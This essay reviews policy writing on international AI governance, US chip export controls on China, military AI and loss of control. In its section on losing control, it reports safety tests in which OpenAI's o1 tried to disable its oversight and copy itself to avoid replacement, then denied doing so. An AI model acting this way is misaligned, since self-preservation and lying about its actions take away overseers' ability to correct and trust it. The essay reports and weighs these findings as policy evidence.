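"The AI Power Paradox" does not deserve credit for all of this, because Canada and France had already made their proposal in 2018. Bremmer may also have had some influence as a member of the UN advisory body that recommended a scientific panel in 2024. James Manyika, one of the body's co-chairs, had also co-chaired CFR's 2019 task force.

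Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, named Bremmer and Suleyman among the optimists whose plans might collide with "cold reality" in "A World Divided Over Artificial Intelligence", a *Foreign Affairs* essay of March 2024. Huq argued that countries were already fighting over chips, technical standards, data and access to algorithms, and he thought the resulting tangle of rules might make an intergovernmental panel on AI impossible. He was too pessimistic about the panel, which the UN has since created. Countries evidently need much less trust to publish a shared assessment than to accept shared limits. But Huq was right about the rules. The UN panel itself found that some countries' AI laws contradict each other and that coordination between jurisdictions is limited.

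### American and Chinese limits

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, also wanted the United States and China to agree on limits, but they would have begun with the two presidents. In "The Path to AI Arms Control", published in *Foreign Affairs*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) wrote that the two countries were the only AI superpowers and had little time to act. They proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet privately to discuss the dangers, and that a group of scientists from both countries advise them. They wrote that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency could come later.

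Bremmer and Suleyman had called the nuclear comparison out of date, because companies control AI and anyone can copy it. Kissinger and Allison agreed that AI differs from nuclear weapons in both ways, and added that it moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. They took from the Cold War the lesson that deadly rivals can still find shared interests, such as keeping weapons away from terrorists. They also argued that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. If that is right, a universal regime with powers over national governments is unrealistic, and the most anyone can expect is a few limits that suit both sides.

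*AI, arms control and the new cold war*, published on The Strategist, an Australian think tank's website, raised a problem with both essays. Washington would be asking Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while using export controls to keep advanced AI chips from China. Suleyman thought Washington could do both. He told the CFR audience that the controls amounted to "a declaration of economic war" but also gave Washington something to bargain with.

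Biden and Xi met in November 2023 and agreed to start talks on military AI, as Marietje Schaake recounts in "The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation". Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This limit is real but narrow, and it probably required neither side to give up much. None of these steps let either country inspect the other's chips or data centres, which was the core of Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal.

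The Trump administration has been openly hostile to the broader idea. In September 2025 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) had made a similar case in January, when it argued that continued American leadership would do more for safety than more treaties. Leadership would give the United States more say over how others use AI, but it doesn't solve the problem of controlling a system that nobody knows how to control, whichever country builds it.

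Nothing like the Geotechnology Stability Board exists either. In July 2026 the UN panel listed the forums where governments, companies and scientists discuss AI, including the AI summits, the OECD, standards bodies and a network of national AI safety institutes. None of these forums can order a company to take down a model, and the panel described each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

### How far behind was China?

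Bremmer and Suleyman wrote little about who was winning the AI race. Two months before their essay, Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that many Americans were overestimating China ("The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", 2023). They wrote that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on American research, and that Chinese developers faced much stricter rules at home. They concluded that the United States could regulate AI without fear that China would surge ahead.

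Toner and Suleyman disagreed at CFR about how far China lagged in language models. She put it roughly two to four years behind, partly because chatbots with unpredictable output are a problem for a state that censors. Suleyman said Chinese models were just below the level of GPT-4. He expected censorship to be easy, because larger models are easier to control.

Suleyman was closer to the truth about the models. Chinese companies have since narrowed the gap to months, and their chatbots avoid forbidden subjects well enough to stay on the market. The United States has kept more of its lead in computing power. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in a later *Foreign Affairs* essay that American companies controlled about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent.

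The policy conclusion of Toner and her co-authors doesn't depend entirely on the size of the gap, since they also doubted that regulation would slow American companies at all. But if regulation did slow those companies, a lead of months would be easier to lose than a lead of years.

### Bremmer's revision

In May 2025 Bremmer returned to the subject in *Foreign Affairs* with "The Technopolar Paradox". He explained in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that technology companies had become even more powerful, as he had expected. His main example was Elon Musk, whose Starlink satellites kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion, and who later refused to extend the service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack.

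But states had also fought back, with export bans, industrial policy and, in China, tight control over technology companies. Global companies such as Apple suffered, while Microsoft and Palantir benefited from their close ties to the American government. Some technology leaders had begun trying to capture the state instead of escaping it. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump and received sweeping authority over the federal bureaucracy. In Bremmer's view, the world now had two centres of power: the United States, where companies increasingly shape policy, and China, where the state directs companies. He now asked whether open societies could survive the fusion of states and technology companies, having earlier asked whether states could contain the companies.

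Some of Bremmer's argument was soon out of date. Musk left his government role at the end of May 2025 and was publicly feuding with Trump within days, which suggests that a president can still drop even the richest ally. Bremmer also raised the possibility that Musk's company xAI was training models on confidential government data, but he supported it only with the words "for all we know."

However, his broader point is a serious problem for the 2023 proposals. Bremmer and Suleyman had relied on states to veto agreements that served companies at the public's expense, but a government that shares the companies' interests has little reason to veto them.

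## CFR fellows on AI governance, chip controls and China

Bremmer feared that the American government would become too close to the AI companies to restrain them, while CFR's Kat Duffy worried that the government had never been able to restrain them.

### Duffy on American AI rules

In a February 2024 CFR podcast episode, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy*, Duffy argued that private investors had paid for the current generation of AI, so the government had little say in how companies built and released it. China and the European Union were writing AI rules, while Congress had not even passed a federal data privacy law. That left most decisions to corporate governance, which exists to manage risks to investors and may work against managing risks to society.

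Duffy wanted the government to start where markets were almost certain to fail. Companies have little reason, for example, to make AI work well in less common languages or to fix gaps in the data that lead a system to repeat old prejudices. She thought public money and incentives could do much to fix these problems, alongside regulation.

She also rejected the idea that any guardrail holds back innovation, arguing that limits can steer investment and reduce waste. That is true of some rules, such as a shared safety standard that saves each company from inventing its own. But she gave no AI example and did not establish which guardrails help. In the same interview, she said many people saw Europe's requirements as barriers to innovation.

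Duffy thought two Supreme Court cases challenging the Chevron doctrine could further weaken the executive branch. Under the doctrine, courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Without it, she warned, judges would have to settle every disputed phrase in a future AI act, slowly and inconsistently. The Court overturned the doctrine in June 2024, but the harm she feared would arise only if Congress passed such an act.

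The other case, Murthy v. Missouri, asked whether officials had illegally pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court had paused a lower court's order against such contacts, but Duffy said agencies were behaving as if the order were still in force. In June 2024 the Court dismissed the challenge because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding when persuasion becomes coercion.

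Duffy had just written "Defending the Year of Democracy" for *Foreign Affairs* with Katie Harbath, who used to run elections policy at Facebook. According to CFR's *The President's Inbox Recap*, the essay examines how AI, cybersecurity and internet governance would affect the more than 80 elections of 2024. On the podcast, Duffy said official silence was dangerous because many of these elections were in countries that earned the platforms little money. American diplomats had been able to warn a company, for example, that ethnic violence was rising in Cameroon and that it wasn't enforcing its own policies there. She also worried that people would stop believing true information once anything could be faked.

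AI fakes mattered less in 2024 than many people had feared. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections. Duffy's concern about foreign influence has proved more justified. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok.

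Her current project, CFR's *LEAD AI*, covers what trustworthy use of AI looks like in practice, what widespread adoption means for national security, what new forms of governance AI needs, and how policy and technical experts can learn from each other. Its premise is that a decision to deploy AI is already a decision about governance. The 24 items in its archive are mostly commentary and events, including an article by Vinh Nguyen and Madhulika Srikumar on why nobody can yet monitor AI agents at scale. The project also held a "Science Fair" series on quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

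LEAD AI's listed funders are foundations rather than AI companies. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for LEAD AI, and the Packard Foundation gave $150,000 in 2026 for work that includes the ethics of AI in war and surveillance. The MacArthur Foundation gave CFR $600,000 in 2024 for a broader technology initiative.

### How the chip controls work

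Duffy's picture of a weak executive branch fits export controls least well, because a 2018 law gives the president broad power over exports and exempts most decisions from ordinary court review. Chris McGuire worked on the controls at Biden's National Security Council before he joined CFR. He explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, that the United States has banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, since October 2022. The limits apply to how many calculations a chip can do per second and how quickly data can move on and off it. Training a model requires both, while running one often depends more on moving data.

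The controls also cover the machines that make chips. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast, McGuire said five American, Dutch and Japanese companies produce the vast majority of the advanced equipment. Because American technology goes into every advanced chip, Washington claims authority over chips that foreign companies design and make. The first Trump administration used this authority in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and the Biden administration then applied it to China as a whole.

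Chinese designers of advanced AI chips must therefore rely on Chinese factories. SMIC owns the best of these, but it is limited to a production process that Nvidia last used for the A100.

A country's supply of computing power depends on how good its chips are and how many it has. The controls reduce both, and their effect grows as models get larger. McGuire estimates that the computing power used in a frontier training run has risen 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a set of chips that could train today's best model in three months would need about a year to train next year's and more than four years to train the one after that.

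### Where the controls leak

Smuggling is the most obvious way around the chip controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites a 2024 *New York Times* report that vendors in Shenzhen had taken part in sales of hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. Sales of that size help a laboratory without greatly changing a country's supply. Large diversions through foreign data centres would be more serious.

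Cloud computing was a bigger gap in the chip controls because it was legal. McGuire said DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud without breaking any law. He saw one advantage, which was that an American company could cut off a customer in an emergency. Sebastian Mallaby, a CFR fellow in international economics, pointed out that it could do so only if it knew who the customer was.

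Huawei also has a stockpile of silicon from TSMC, which made nearly three million pieces for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Huawei's best chip uses two pieces, so these are enough for about 1.5 million chips, nearly four times the highest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 production. But each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of this memory to limit Huawei to between 200,000 and 300,000 finished chips in 2025.

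Hardware controls also do nothing about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A Chinese company can ask an American model for physics problems and solutions instead of paying physicists to write them. Each American advance therefore makes it easier for Chinese companies to catch up, although distillation can't replace all of the training or any of the computing power needed to serve users.

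### McGuire's case for strict controls

McGuire's best evidence is a comparison of Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and he expected the ratio to reach seventeen by late 2027. Huawei hopes to compensate by making more chips, so he assumed production figures for it at least twice as high as the top public estimates.

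| Year | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips, on generous assumptions | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 0.8 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its production grows fivefold. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives a lower figure, under 1 percent of the computing capacity that American competitors produce. Small errors in McGuire's assumptions probably wouldn't change the result.

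Adam Segal wrote the outlook *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* with McGuire, Duffy and three other fellows. In it, he cautioned that Chinese chipmakers may overstate or understate their progress because they face political pressure at home and scrutiny abroad. Huawei's roadmap might be an example.

McGuire used these figures to attack President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip then approved for sale. Three million H200s would be about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026, and more than double Huawei's entire output on the generous assumptions. McGuire thought China could not otherwise acquire that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029.

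### Mallaby's doubts

Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but had changed his mind by 2026. The Wire China summarises his *New York Times* essay as saying that the controls had failed and that the United States and China needed an agreement on AI safety. On the podcast with McGuire, he said Chinese models were only three to six months behind. He argued that with a gap that small, how quickly a country puts AI to work in its companies and armed forces may matter more than whether it has the best model.

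McGuire replied that if China were as good at building models and faster at using them, the United States would be behind. He also said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, keep naming computing power as their main constraint.

Both men's figures can be right, because McGuire counts the chips Huawei makes, while Mallaby looks at the models Chinese companies train with every chip they can get. By the UN panel's figures, China has about a fifth as much capacity as the United States in the largest known AI clusters, a much bigger share than Huawei's output would suggest. The controls have very likely left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, but it is far less certain how much they have widened the American lead in models.

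Mallaby's more original objection is that by choosing in 2022 to deny AI to China, Washington gave up the chance to work with China to keep dangerous AI from everyone else. Open models worry him most, because users can remove their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off hackers who used their models in an attack in Mexico, but no developer can cut off someone running a downloaded copy. Mallaby wants a bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States and China would supply AI to other countries that agreed not to use it in open and dangerous forms.

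McGuire agreed that open models were a problem, but said the best ones were Chinese, so slowing China was the first step. He believed that Beijing sees arms control as a trick that helped America defeat the Soviet Union, and that offering chips would have given away the technology for nothing. He added that China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than two decades after it opened for signature.

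Mallaby hasn't shown that the chip controls are blocking a deal. Biden and Xi reached an agreement on nuclear weapons two years after the controls began, so the two governments can cooperate on narrow dangers while competing over chips. But McGuire's claim that there was "no chance" of cooperation in 2022 is also hard to accept, since the administration chose not to try. Mallaby had recently visited China, where he found company leaders and academics debating how to align AI with human intentions.

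### American policy in late 2026

McGuire called the second Trump administration's policy incoherent. The administration banned the H20 in April 2025, reversed the ban in July and approved the H200 in December. It also stopped enforcing Biden's global rules on data centres without replacing them. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the export control bureau pressed staff for months in 2026 to approve H200 sales faster.

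On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department acted against the cloud loophole. Its new rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Exporters will also need licences to ship to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

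The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer. American officials have investigated the company since 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into chip diversion.

McGuire had asked for something like this, but the rule, as reported, concerns chips shipped abroad, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. Brookings' *Ball game's over* had warned that extending controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies from the global market. That risk is real if buyers in Malaysia or Brazil have another supplier, but on McGuire's figures Huawei can't make enough chips to become one soon.

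### Armies, hackers and invisible agents

In the outlook by McGuire and colleagues, Jessica Brandt argued that the United States and China are competing in several AI races, including to use AI in their security services and to shape international norms, and that either could lead in one and trail in another. Michael Horowitz applied this argument to the Pentagon, which he said was still mostly experimenting, even with proven forms of AI. Congress had provided billions of dollars, and he wanted the department's leaders to spend more of it on AI for use close to the battlefield and on testing whether the models were reliable.

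By June 2026, the Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) cited confirmed uses of AI in American operations in Venezuela and Iran. Horowitz's description was therefore out of date for at least some units, though adoption could still have been slow outside these few prominent operations.

Nguyen made the most detailed security argument, that organisations can't see what AI is doing inside their own systems and that hostile states exploit this. Chinese state hackers had used AI agents to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an intrusion campaign autonomously. In another set of breaches, attackers hijacked the digital identities of machines to get into more than 700 organisations. Over 80 percent of American workers were using AI tools that their employers had not approved. Nguyen's remedies include monitoring AI use, repeatedly checking machine identities and reviewing all AI-written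 code before it goes live.

These are sensible precautions, but his figures don't support his claim that mistrust slows adoption. More than 80 percent of critical infrastructure companies in the United States, Britain and Germany had deployed AI-written code, although 70 percent rated its security risk as moderate or high. This strengthens the case for mandatory checks, because companies evidently won't wait until they feel safe.

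Segal noted that Chinese influence operators had used generative AI on a large scale in 2025. He did not estimate how many people they persuaded.

### Losing control of AI

Duffy came closest to treating loss of control as a policy problem. In the outlook, she cited safety tests in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight and copy itself to avoid replacement, then denied doing so in 99 percent of confrontations. She didn't mention that the testers had strongly urged the model to pursue a goal, or that it tried to disable its oversight in only about 5 percent of those trials. Even so, a system that lies about its actions is hard to correct. Her main questions were who should be legally responsible for an AI agent and whether agents might have rights. Liability could make companies more careful but would be little use against a system that nobody could stop.

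Nguyen's proposed monitoring would help catch an agent that misbehaves on its own as well as one that a hacker controls. Mallaby's proposed treaty would do less, because it mainly targets terrorists who use open models. A company could lose control of a closed model in its own data centre without breaking the treaty.

McGuire wrote that AI's improvements were becoming self-reinforcing and might lead to a "takeoff", which he treated mainly as a reason to stay ahead of China. He also observed that safety regulation at home would be harder to pass if Chinese companies closed the gap. This suggests a better argument for chip controls than the one he made. A lead of a year or two could let American companies slow down when a model looked dangerous, but only if they or the government were willing to use the lead that way, and McGuire never says they should.

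He mentioned a useful precedent from the Cold War, when the United States quietly cooperated with the Soviet Union on the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods for keeping AI systems under control might serve the United States and China in the same way, and it wouldn't require selling China any chips.

### Three expectations for 2026

McGuire expected AI to be able to complete projects in 2026 that take a person a week. When he wrote, the best public model could solve, half the time, software problems that take experts nearly five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. That is more than three working days but short of a week, so McGuire was slightly too optimistic about public models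 and right about the pace. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

The fellows' expectations about the H200 proved less accurate. McGuire wrote that exports could give China a two- to three-year boost in computing power in 2026 alone, and Horowitz bet that they would help Chinese companies compete at the frontier. But by mid-May, according to Brookings, Chinese companies had bought none because Beijing objected. Some sales may have followed. McGuire had called Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Beijing still objected when Washington offered the much better H200, so it may care more about building its own chip industry than he thought.

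Duffy expected the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems to take full effect in August 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Those fines apply to banned practices; breaking the high-risk rules carries a maximum of €15 million or 3 percent. The EU then postponed the requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, so she could have warned her readers that the date might change. She was right, though, that governments would find AI rules much harder to implement than to write.
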